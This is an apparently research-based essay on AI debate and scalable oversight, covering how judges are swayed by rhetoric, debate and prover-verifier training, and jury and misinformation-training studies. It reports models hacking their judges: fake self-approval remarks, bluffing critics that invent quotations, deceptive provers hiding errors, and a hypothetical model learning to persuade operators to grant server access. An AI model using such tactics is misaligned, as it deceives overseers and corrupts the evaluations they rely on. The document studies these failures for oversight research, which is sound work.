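| Which side was manipulated | 88 | 47.7% (63.2%) | 52.3% (51.2%) |
| Which technique it used | 33 | 45.5% (60.2%) | 39.4% (53.0%) |

The 88 people who identified the manipulated side chose it much less often than the others did, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. But they were no better at finding the culprit. With so few people, this comparison is imprecise, and the results are consistent with their doing anywhere from about 11 points worse to about 14 points better.

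Noticing manipulative rhetoric might not make judges more accurate, because they can lose as many correct verdicts as they gain. Suppose the manipulator is right in 50 of 100 debates and judges have no other information about which side is right. If they side with the manipulator 63% of the time, they get 31.5 verdicts right when the manipulator is right and 18.5 when the manipulator is wrong, for a total of 50. If they notice the rhetoric and side with the manipulator only 48% of the time, they get 24 and 26 right, which also adds up to 50.

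Judges could have done better by ignoring the rhetoric and returning to the evidence, as selective discounting requires. The flat accuracy suggests that many of them marked down the side that used the rhetoric instead of discounting only the rhetoric. But judges gave their verdicts before they were asked about bias, so they may have called a side biased because they had just rejected it. In that case, noticing the rhetoric did not change their verdicts.

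Noticing these techniques would help a judge more if liars used them more often than honest debaters did. The detectors described earlier would measure the ratio between the two rates. Liu and colleagues fixed it at one to one, and nobody knows what it would be in debates between trained models.

Judges were also poor at detecting manipulation. Of those who judged a manipulated debate, 55.2% reported bias, but so did 48.6% of those who judged an original one. This gives a d′, the measure of discrimination, of about 0.17, compared with about 1.1 for the untrained judge in the opening example of ten true and ten false claims. A course that only made people more likely to suspect manipulation would raise a false-alarm rate that is already close to half. Judges who said they were familiar with the technique used in their debate followed it just as often as those who weren't. That is discouraging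 for courses built around lists of tricks, though familiarity is not the same as practice.

### Speaking order and physical evidence

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the original debates, at 75% and 32%. If speaking first gives so large an advantage, it matters more than any of the four techniques, and a developer could deal with it by running each debate in both orders.

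The experiment can't establish that, however. The truthful side always spoke first in two of the mysteries and always second in the other two, and the mysteries differed greatly in difficulty. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one mystery to 72% on another. The apparent effect of speaking order may partly be due to two of the mysteries being easier.

Judging by those explanations, people who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who relied on anything else, such as opportunity or suspicious behaviour. This is weak support for teaching judges to attend to evidence, because it is a correlation and most of it comes from one story, about a stolen diamond necklace. In that story, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't, many of whom focused on a colonel's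 large pockets and overlooked some heel marks. In the story of a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest (63% against 76%), and almost no one cited it in the two hardest stories.

Attention to evidence didn't protect judges from rhetoric either. In manipulated debates, judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the manipulator 69% of the time, slightly more often than judges overall. That makes sense if the rhetoric affected which evidence seemed important.

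### Training a generator with a critic

Liu and colleagues chose the tricks themselves. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a paper from Google DeepMind, examines which tricks models find on their own. The team trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. They used the problems' known answers to measure progress but not to give rewards.

A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters. As the generator, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it wrote a critique of that solution. Each role had reasoning that neither the judge nor the other debater could see. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. It read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the generator, the generator received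 a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updated the model in both roles but not the judge.

For comparison, they also trained the generator without a critic. Its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, and the judge's verdicts corresponded less and less with the truth. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. A model trained on the known answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the known answers.

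The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because on a task without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment. But the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debates and spent half of the training on the critic, and slower learning would also delay judge hacking. However, both debaters seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through, with no collapse afterwards, which suggests that slower learning doesn't fully explain the stability.

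The generator without a critic produced the crude remarks mentioned earlier, in which a model approved its own answer in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them later. In a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile, the generator assumed that the ninth letter would always be the first one typed after lunch and reached a wrong answer of 128. It then added several remarks from an invented critic who could find no flaws, and the judge accepted the solution. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

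In every version of the experiment, the researchers told the judge to "ignore persuasive language". This is the simplest form of selective discounting, and it did not stop a model that could try thousands of variations from finding ones that worked. The instruction may have slowed the decline, but the researchers did not test a judge without it. Adding a critic helped where the instruction alone was not enough. In one debate, the generator's answer depended on a cubic equation having three positive roots at a certain value. The critic replied, in under 100 words, that the equation has only one real root there, and the judge ruled against the generator.

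### Why the critic needed a word limit

Critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments with no length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The generator's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The long critiques persuaded the judge even though it had been told to assess them carefully and that the critic had to look for flaws even in correct solutions.

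The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. All three limits kept training stable. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate, though the generator's accuracy held up. The limit spares the judge from correcting for length, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, but a critic may not have room to explain a subtle error. The researchers regard the limit as a stopgap and think that debate training probably produces judge hacking by default with current models.

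One set of instructions told the critic that its first duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did. But because it earned nothing when the judge accepted a solution, it later almost never conceded and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. Some of its objections identified steps the generator had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

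The researchers largely tolerate a dishonest critic. After training, they would keep only the generator's first answer, so the critic may lie as long as its attacks make that answer better. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the judge should distrust the critic's assertions, and a course that taught people to do so would be teaching them how debate is meant to work. But the judge must still take the critic's objections seriously when they are correct.

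How easily debaters can exploit a judge depends on the judge. The researchers weakened theirs by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, so that it could seldom work out a problem for itself. The critic then began to bluff. It made up quotations from the generator's solution, claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the generator reply to the critique made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved without a reply. The replies were also full of bold type and accusations, so a calmer tone does not explain the improvement.

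*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also describes a similar experiment by another group, in which a weaker judge ruled on mathematical solutions after hearing a critic. The solutions again became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so judge hacking increased during training instead of decreasing. The problems were easier, and the model could solve most of them from the start, so the critic had few real errors to find. The other group also restricted how long the model could reason. It is hard to say which of the differences between the two experiments mattered.

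A judge who believes spurious objections already rejects too many correct answers. Being more suspicious of the critic would improve that judge's decisions, but being more suspicious of the answers would make them worse.

### A judge that had learned to agree less

One training experiment began by making the judge harder to persuade. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate stories that the judge could not read. They wanted GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but it sided with consultants 72% of the time even though consultants were right only half the time. So they first fine-tuned it on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate in both formats, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy better.

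This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to training a debate judge to be sceptical, and it did not harm debate. But the judge was trained to imitate human verdicts on particular arguments, not to discount persuasiveness, and reluctance to agree was only part of what it learned.

At first the new judge accepted only 36% of the consultant's answers. After the consultant had trained against it, the judge accepted about half, and its verdicts were no more accurate than before. The extra persuasiveness did not come from evidence. The trained consultant quoted the story about 70% less, though the amount varied so much that this drop is barely distinguishable from chance, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated the first. Much of what it had learned seems to have been specific to this judge. When the researchers tried a different judge, GPT-4o, the correlation between win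 rates under the two judges was only 0.51 for consultants, compared with 0.98 for debaters.

By contrast, debaters trained against the same judge nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim is easier to spot beside a well-supported one, so repetition and bluster are less effective when there is an opponent.

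Rebuttals contributed little. Judges averaged 77% accuracy in debates, 75% when they read two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's argument, and 68% with one consultant. They were as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater could reply, as after two-round debates. On these questions, then, a judge could have discounted the rebuttals with almost no loss of accuracy, but discounting the quotations would have made the judge much less accurate. The debaters, which were small models even for the time, may just have been bad at refutation. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, a reply clearly helped the weakened judge.

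### Verifiers that retrain after every round

In all of these experiments the judge stayed the same while the debaters trained. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues also retrained the judge, called the verifier, between rounds. They explain that a trick that worked in one round failed in the next because the verifier had trained on it, so the prover had to find another.

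The deceptive prover's tricks became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is three, so the father is 45. In the first round, the prover set the problem up correctly and then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round its arithmetic was correct, but it worked out Shawna's age by multiplying 3 by 5 instead of 3 by 3, and concluded that the father was 75. A reader who had learned to check the arithmetic would catch the first error but miss the second.

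The verifier became harder to fool. The deceptive prover needed more and more training to find a trick that worked, and against some of the larger verifiers it found none after the first round. But people, who were not retrained in this way, seemed to do worse on the later deceptive solutions than on the early ones in a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

The most valuable output of the prover-verifier game was the helpful prover's solutions, which remained as easy to check as those of the original model. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, it became accurate, but its solutions eventually became close to unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many mistakes in checking them as they had before the training. However, the game improved accuracy only about half as much as training for right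 answers alone, a shortfall the researchers call the legibility tax.

In one version of the game, the researchers changed the reward to put the assigned role ahead of convincingness, and the verifier no longer became steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and deceptive provers had drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about correctness. Trainers could make the same mistake in a course on manipulation if they show operators honest messages in one style and manipulative messages in another. Trainees would score well on the course's own test but still be fooled by manipulative messages written in the honest style.

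Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, have since tried to remove the legibility tax by splitting the prover's job between two models. The solver is trained only to get the right answer, and the translator rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it, without changing the answer. On school mathematics problems, the solver got 57.0% of answers right and the translator 56.9%, while a single prover trained in a similar way to the original got 22.3%. The models were small and old, and the single prover could not reason privately before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee concede may have lowered its accuracy. The translated solutions looked shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, so it is unknown whether anyone finds them easier to check.

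These games also require known answers, but scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers aren't known. Developers could train verifiers or people on questions with known answers and hope the skill carries over, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test this.

### Training against a judge who discounts

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters against a judge who had learned to discount persuasiveness, so the effects of such training can only be inferred.

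Suppose a debater can put effort into finding evidence or into rhetoric. Each unit of effort raises its expected reward by the weight the judge gives to that kind of material. Effort also subtracts from the reward, and each additional unit subtracts more than the last, so e units on evidence and r on rhetoric subtract (e² + r²)/2 in total. The debater then does best by making each effort equal to the judge's weight. A judge who gives both a weight of 1 gets one unit of each. A general discounter who gives both a weight of 0.5 gets half a unit of each, which is the same mixture with half as much evidence. A selective discounter who gives evidence a weight of 1 and rhetoric a weight of 0 gets one unit of evidence and no rhetoric. If a judge counts both against the debater, the debater does best by arguing badly and provides neither.

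The model leaves out a lot. If a word limit fixes the total effort, general discounting doesn't change how debaters divide it, and many training methods rescale rewards so that their size hardly matters. Even then, the signal in favour of honesty would be weaker, as in the earlier model of a judge with stray impressions. One of the mathematics experiments suggests how a judge who is hard to persuade could hold back an honest debater. The researchers rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whichever side was right. Other training had shown that the critic model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent or too hard to persuade.

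Selective discounting looks better, but its value would change as the debaters adapted. Suppose a course teaches judges to distrust jargon. Debaters who lose when they use jargon will stop using it, whether or not they are lying, so judges will no longer be able to catch liars by it. The debates will still be better for having less jargon, as long as the judges keep penalising it.

A dishonest debater will most likely exploit whatever the judge still trusts. If the judge trusts quotations, the debater can use misleading ones, or invent them if no software checks them, as the bluffing critic showed. The programs that passed evaluators' tests in the work of Wen and colleagues may be another example, unless bugs in the training produced that result. Teaching judges to discount a particular cue therefore seems likely to stop helping sooner than teaching them to make a habit of checking claims,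 though debaters can learn what judges fail to check.

Debaters would also adapt much faster than people can retrain. A course might run once a year, while a model can go through many thousands of debates in a single training run. Debaters may also be able to exploit the same blind spot on every question. When the DeepMind researchers used only a fifth of their problems, skill at winning over the judge still carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses stay much the same across problems, while the mathematics needed changes with each one.

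This creates a particular risk for a company whose operators are also its judges. If their verdicts train the model, it will learn which arguments still persuade people who have taken the course. When one of those people later has to decide whether to give the model access to a server, the model may already have been trained against the defences the course was meant to provide. Keeping only the generator's first answer doesn't remove the risk, because the same model learned to write that answer for those judges.

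## What training in scepticism does to judgment

Most of the evidence on how training in scepticism changes people's judgment comes from mock trials and news-rating experiments, so applying it to debate judges is an inference. But many of these experiments measured responses to good and bad claims separately, so they can show whether training made people better at telling them apart or only made them reject more claims.

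The difference matters because a debate judge compares two answers. Suppose the judge scores each answer for how believable it seems and picks the higher score. If training lowers both scores by the same amount, no verdict changes. The judge's accuracy depends on how often a true claim scores higher than a false one, which researchers call the area under the curve, or AUC. Guessing gives 50%. If the scores follow normal curves of equal spread, AUC equals Φ(d′/√2). The untrained judge in the opening example of ten true and ten false claims had a d′ of about 1.1 and would pick the true claim from a pair 78% of the time, as would the judge who had only become more reluctant. A loss of discrimination always does harm, but equal doubt about both sides does little, as in the earlier weighting model, unless the judge has stray impressions to fall back on.

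### Jurors warned about eyewitnesses

Jurors, like debate judges, hear two sides argue about something they cannot investigate themselves. American courts have warned jurors for decades about one very persuasive kind of evidence, a witness's identification of the defendant. In 2012 the New Jersey courts introduced a much more detailed warning. The trial judge explains that memory does not work like a video recording, that a confident witness may be wrong, and that a police officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect may give this away to the witness.

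Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 people a video of a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In the strong version, the officer did not know who the suspect was, showed the witness eight photographs and said the culprit might not be among them. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no such warning and showed only five photographs, although the New Jersey instruction recommends at least six. The trial judge then read either the New Jersey instruction or a short standard one from Florida.

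The table also includes two experiments by other researchers that Papailiou and colleagues describe. Greene tested the Telfaire instruction, a shorter warning from the 1970s. Pawlenko and colleagues gave students a 24-slide lesson on what makes an identification reliable. In the last column, a conviction on strong evidence counts as a correct acceptance and a conviction on weak evidence as an error.

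| Experiment | What jurors received | Convicted on strong evidence | Convicted on weak evidence | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papailiou and colleagues | Standard instruction | 26% | 23% | 0.1 |
| Papailiou and colleagues | New Jersey instruction | 12% | 9% | 0.2 |
| Greene | No warning | 41% | 3% | 1.7 |
| Greene | Telfaire instruction | 7% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% | about 0 |
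| Pawlenko and colleagues | Slide lesson | 55% | 16% | 1.1 |

The New Jersey instruction cut convictions by more than half, whether the evidence was strong or weak. But jurors hardly distinguished strong evidence from weak under the standard instruction, so they had little discrimination to lose. The experiment therefore shows only that the warning failed to help them tell the two apart. With about 84 people in each group, it could also have missed a change of up to 16 points in the gap between the conviction rates for strong and weak evidence.

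Greene's result looks worse for warnings. Taken at face value, the fall in d′ would cut a juror's chance of picking the stronger of two testimonies from 88% to 61%. But this estimate is uncertain. If the warning had only made jurors more reluctant to convict, convictions on weak evidence should have dropped from 3% to about 0.1%, and one or two people could account for the difference between that and the observed rate.

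Later studies of the New Jersey instruction mostly found weaker effects. *Henderson Instructions* (Dillon, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested it on 468 mock jurors. The instruction made them more sceptical of the identification whatever its quality, but did not change their verdicts. *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony* (Jones, Bergold and colleagues, 2017) tested several versions on 452 people, and none affected verdicts. Expert testimony lowered convictions whether the evidence was good or bad.

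Discussion among jurors did not make the instructions more effective. In *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom*, Bergold, Jones and colleagues (2021) had 79 juries of five to nine people deliberate on an attempted-rape case, and the instructions changed neither the jurors' individual verdicts nor the juries' verdicts. The juries did convict more often when the police had followed good procedures, but they also tended to convict more often when conditions at the scene made identification less reliable, such as when the attacker had a weapon. *The effectiveness of judicial instructions on eyewitness evidence* (2020) reports that the instructions used in Victoria, Australia, did not improve sensitivity to the quality of eyewitness evidence either. Its statistical method can provide evidence that there is no effect, rather than only fail to find one.

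So a warning that an employer reads out to staff may well change nothing. If it has any effect, these studies suggest it will change how much doubt staff have.

### The lesson that raised convictions

Pawlenko and colleagues' slide lesson is the exception. It roughly halved convictions on weak evidence and raised convictions on strong evidence from about 30% to 55%, an increase that distrust alone could not have produced.

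Papailiou and colleagues offer several explanations for why their own instruction did so much less. It took 15 minutes to read in a trial of about 35 minutes, so jurors heard a great deal about the failings of witnesses. It mentions problems such as "high levels of stress" but doesn't tell jurors how to decide when stress is too high. Jurors may also have taken the time the judge spent on the subject as a sign that this witness was unreliable. The students saw the slides before the case began, apparently from the researchers, so they had no reason to read them as a hint about the witness. Staff who have to attend a course on manipulative AI could easily take it as a hint that their employer distrusts the system they work with.

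Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, point out that the instructions that made jurors more sensitive in earlier experiments all trained them in how to judge, rather than giving general warnings. Helm and Chen then tested whether numbers would help. Participants judged real identifications by witnesses to a staged laptop theft. Some first read a warning that a convincing witness may be wrong. Others read that witnesses are right about 65% of the time when their confidence is low, 75% when it is moderate and 95% when it is high. Neither text had any detectable benefit.

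This is discouraging for the plan to give operators detectors that report how often deceptive AIs use a given kind of argument, because the second text contained similar figures. But those figures were a poor match for the experiment, in which half of the identifications were false. Anyone who believed that even hesitant witnesses are right 65% of the time would have trusted too many of them. An operator who learns ratios from one set of conversations and applies them to another could make the same mistake.

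Training also seems to work only for some kinds of flaw. According to *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification*, one form of instruction had made jurors sensitive to bad police procedure, but no study had made them sensitive to poor conditions at the scene. That may be because it is easier to check whether an officer knew who the suspect was than to judge how much a minute of bad light matters. Jones, Bergold and Penrod (2020), in *Improving juror sensitivity to specific eyewitness factors*, varied eight factors one at a time and found that instructions did not make jurors more sensitive to any of them. Instructions helped only when the researchers combined factors into extremely good or extremely bad identifications. The arguments in a debate between two strong models will seldom differ that obviously.

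### Jurors who heard an opposing expert

Debate relies on an opponent to expose mistakes, as courts do when each side calls its own expert. Results with mock jurors are mixed.

In one experiment, jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence called an expert whose research methods were either good or bad. Some jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticised those methods. Jurors who read the prosecution expert's testimony became sceptical of experts in general, and they convicted more often whether or not the defence expert's methods were sound and whether or not the prosecution expert had criticised them.

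This is the most worrying courtroom result for debate, because the content of the refutation made no difference. Nobody had trained these jurors in scepticism, and the disagreement alone produced general discounting. But the jurors had no practical way to check a dispute about research methods. Debate protocols are meant to narrow a dispute until the judge can check what remains, or to let debaters prove that their quotations are accurate.

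Another experiment was more encouraging. A forensic expert gave invalid testimony about a hair comparison, and a defence expert's rebuttal led to more not guilty verdicts, while the trial judge's instructions had no effect. But all 155 jurors heard invalid testimony, so general distrust of experts would also have increased not guilty verdicts.

Who delivers the criticism may matter. Papailiou and colleagues mention work by Cutler and others in which an expert called by one side made jurors more sensitive to the quality of an identification, while a neutral expert made them more sceptical overall. The proposed reason is that people examine what a partisan says but accept what a trusted source says without much thought. If so, a critic in a debate is better placed than a company trainer to teach judges to tell good arguments from bad ones. This is only a possibility, because the transcript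 experiment points the other way.

### The dispute over inoculation

Much larger experiments have tested scepticism about news. Psychologists call it inoculation when people are exposed to a weakened form of manipulation so that they resist the real thing later. The best-known examples are two browser games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, which introduce players to common techniques of online misinformation. Early evaluations usually compared average ratings of news items before and after play, and reported success.

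The gap between how often a reader accepts true items and false ones can grow even if the reader gets no better at telling them apart. Suppose a reader accepts 93% of true items and 69% of false ones before a course, and 69% of true items and 31% of false ones after it. The gap grows from 24 points to 38, but the reader has only become stricter, because d′, which measures the ability to tell true items from false ones, is 1.0 both times.

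*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) therefore reanalysed five studies of the two games with a method that separates discrimination from response bias. Where the studies had used comparable true and false items, players did not get better at telling them apart, but they called more items of both kinds false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham consider this potentially harmful, because refusing to believe good evidence about a vaccine can do more damage than believing a false story about phone masts.

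Two larger analyses then reached opposite conclusions. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without adding response bias. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no better at discriminating.

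The misleading averages cannot explain this disagreement, because both analyses separated discrimination from response bias, but the choice of test items might. If the false items are full of fear and conspiracy and the true ones are dull, a player who has learned to reject anything dramatic will score well. The same player will do badly when the true items are dramatic too, which may be why Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found no benefit with comparable items. The wording of the question may also matter. In some of the original studies, experimenters asked people how reliable an item was, and in others how manipulative it was. Learning to recognise manipulation should help more with the second question, because a manipulative item can be true.

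Analysts also have to make many small decisions about data that others collected. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), a published plan for another meta-analysis, shows how much discretion they have. It reduces rating scales to "accurate" and "not accurate" and drops answers at the midpoint. A reader who was unsure of everything before a course and calls everything false afterwards would then be counted only after it. Where several courses share one control group, the analyst has to pool the courses or pick one. Choices like these could hide a small real effect or make one appear where there is none.

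Two of Simchon's co-authors, Lewandowsky and van der Linden, had helped write earlier studies that favoured inoculation, so they had an interest in the result. That does not make their analysis wrong, and it covers more experiments than the others. But for now it is unclear whether inoculation improves discrimination at all, and a company should not assume that a course modelled on it will.

The network meta-analysis gives a clearer result for financial incentives, which improved discrimination without making people stricter. The payments were probably for correct answers, so readers would have lost money by rejecting a true item as well as by believing a false one.

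### Adding a reminder that persuasion is not proof of falsehood

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most relevant to operator training. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, they taught persuasion strategies to language models and to people, with and without a reminder that a persuasive claim may still be true.

To decide what to teach, the researchers had GPT-4o label the tactics in 214,646 claims, in 51 languages, that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. They sorted the tactics into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Fear, conspiracy and fabrication tended to appear together. The briefing described the groups, how common each was and which tended to occur together.

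It left out how often true claims use the same strategies, which is the number a reader most needs. The collection could hardly supply it, because fact-checkers had rated only 4.3% of the claims true. Without that number, the reminder that a persuasion strategy shows "how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true" becomes important.

The test used 280 short claims about recent events, such as the 2024 Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, and the 40 true ones came from news outlets and official sources. Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7 while playing the parts of 50 American adults. The accuracy question in the table asked the model to consider whether the claim was accurate to the best of its knowledge. For each model, the table covers the true claims and the false claims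 about which it reported having no factual knowledge.

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini: true, false | GPT-4o-mini: AUC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: true, false | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03, 3.75 | 60% | 5.26, 4.38 | 68% |
| Accuracy question | 3.89, 3.65 | 59% | 5.11, 3.95 | 70% |
| Reminder only | 4.19, 3.78 | 63% | 5.45, 4.17 | 74% |
| Strategies only | 4.20, 2.90 | 77% | 4.82, 4.38 | 60% |
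| Strategies and reminder | 4.69, 3.03 | 78% | 5.40, 3.44 | 81% |

When Gemini learned the strategies without the reminder, it rated true claims lower than before and false claims the same. This is worse than a general discount, which would have lowered both. Adding the reminder made this the most useful briefing of all. For GPT-4o-mini, nearly all of the change in how well it ranked the claims came from the strategies. The reminder raised its ratings of true claims and, slightly, of false ones.

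The reminder the models read was also longer than one sentence. It told them to assess a claim's plausibility separately from its style, and to be sceptical only of claims that were both implausible and full of persuasion strategies. This is close to telling them to discount selectively, and the experiment cannot show which part of the reminder helped.

The choice of claims probably makes the briefing look more effective than it is. Guo and colleagues had given GPT-4o a list of persuasion strategies to use in writing four fifths of the false claims. The true claims were plain statements, for example that more than 60 heads of state and government attended a meeting in Davos. The researchers matched true and false claims for length, but apparently not for rhetoric. A model could do well on such a test just by marking down rhetorical claims, which makes it more surprising that Gemini did worse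 after learning to spot rhetoric.

### The same briefing given to people

Guo and colleagues then randomly assigned 749 American adults to the same five briefings. People who learned the strategies also practised on three claims and received feedback. Everyone then rated 20 claims, of which 7 were true.

| Briefing | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 3.03 | 76% |
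| Reminder only | 5.08 | 3.12 | 76% |
| Accuracy question | 5.09 | 2.92 | 78% |
| Strategies only | 5.09 | 2.94 | 79% |
| Strategies and reminder | 5.08 | 2.80 | 80% |

Belief in true claims was virtually the same in every group, which the courtroom warnings did not achieve, and the harm seen in Gemini did not appear in people. This result is the best evidence so far that people can learn about persuasion without becoming cynical. People who learned the strategies without the reminder believed true claims just as much as those who received it.

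The benefit is much less certain. With the full briefing, the gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than with no briefing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.58. The rise in AUC from 76% to 80% is barely significant, and became so only after the researchers excluded three people who had used a leaked link to the survey.

The full briefing helped more with unfamiliar claims. When people said they had known little about the topic, it widened the gap by 0.42 points (0.03 to 0.80), from 1.66. When they had known more, it widened the gap by only 0.04. Guo and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, and a formal test confirmed that the effect of the briefings depended on familiarity. This suggests that knowing persuasion strategies can partly substitute for knowing the subject, which would help someone judging questions that nobody can readily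 check.

There are reasons for caution. People rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced their ratings. About 15% of those who had to learn the strategies dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so the people who stayed may have been more diligent. The full briefing added almost seven minutes to a typical session, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time and effort. People rarely mentioned what they had learned when they explained their ratings. They named a taught strategy for 4.1% of false claims, compared with 1.3% among people who had no briefing.

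Guo and colleagues also found that a model wrote more believable falsehoods when it knew the strategies and how they combine. In a test with 2,000 new false claims, simulated readers gave these falsehoods an average rating of 2.94, instead of 2.68. Giving the readers the full briefing more than offset this increase. But because every claim was false, the test cannot show whether the briefed readers had become better judges or only harder to convince.

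### Training models to resist and to accept persuasion

Many debate judges are language models, and researchers have trained models to resist persuasion. The risks of one-sided training are clear in that research.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) includes a training example in which the model has to say whether the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, are from San Francisco. Someone argues that the team moved there from Philadelphia in 1962 and later changed its name to represent the whole state. In the target reply, the model sticks to "yes" and accuses the speaker of "strategic repetition". But the speaker repeated nothing and offered some relevant history, which the model dismissed without considering it. A model trained on enough examples like this could learn to discount arguments in general while appearing to learn how to recognise manipulation.

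Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, measured the effect of training models only to resist persuasion. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored well if it was correct or led to correct answers later in the conversation. They then trained other models to prefer the better replies. One version used only cases in which the model should resist persuasion, another used only cases in which it should accept it, and a third used an equal mixture. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model.

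| Training | Adopted misinformation | Kept a right answer when challenged | Switched to a right answer when corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 55% | 62% |
| Accept only | 86% | 42% | 66% |
| Resist only | 15% | 51% | 14% |
| Both | 23% | 80% | 69% |

The model trained only to resist scored best on the standard test in the first column, in which an adversary argues only for falsehoods. But it accepted hardly any corrections, and it defended its own right answers no better than the untrained model did. Its results varied a lot between training runs, and in some runs it learned to refuse to answer at all. Two smaller models showed the more familiar trade-off, in which resistance improved a good deal but acceptance of corrections collapsed.

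Balanced training improved both, and it also helped a model work better with a weaker partner. Without this training, the strong model's final answers were often worse when it spoke first, because the weaker model could then persuade it to abandon a correct answer.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made one of the balanced models switch answers. The other speaker's apparent confidence had no detectable influence. The model switched when it assigned a high probability to the new answer and a low probability to its old one. In effect, it had learned to discount confidence, as selective discounting requires. But it relied on its own probability estimates, which work for trivia but may fail on the harder questions for which people want debate.

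Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, extended the idea to harder questions and longer conversations. They sent each model three successive persuasive messages, arguing for the right answer if the model had been wrong and for a wrong one if it had been right. On professional-level exam questions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B adopted the right answer 99% of the time and abandoned it 97% of the time, so it agreed with almost anything. GPT-4o did better, at 85% and 51%. Balanced training raised the small model's accuracy after misleading messages about safety from 4% to 77%. According to Tan and colleagues, neither resistance training alone nor an instruction to be "cautious and critical" improved both resistance and openness to correction.

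Balanced training is the best-supported way to make a judge harder to fool without making it ignore corrections. But the training requires questions with known answers, and nobody seems to have tried an equivalent course with people. Guo's participants practised on three claims, while a model can train on thousands.

### How far this carries over to debate

The news experiments resemble consultancy, since readers judged one claim at a time and nobody replied. In a debate, an opponent can supply facts that a reader lacks about an unfamiliar claim, so a course on persuasion strategies may add less. The false claims in Guo and colleagues' test were also designed to use more of these strategies than the true ones, but two debaters that are copies of one model, trained for the same reward, would probably use much the same rhetoric. In the detective debates, judges who noticed the rhetoric were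 no more accurate than the rest.

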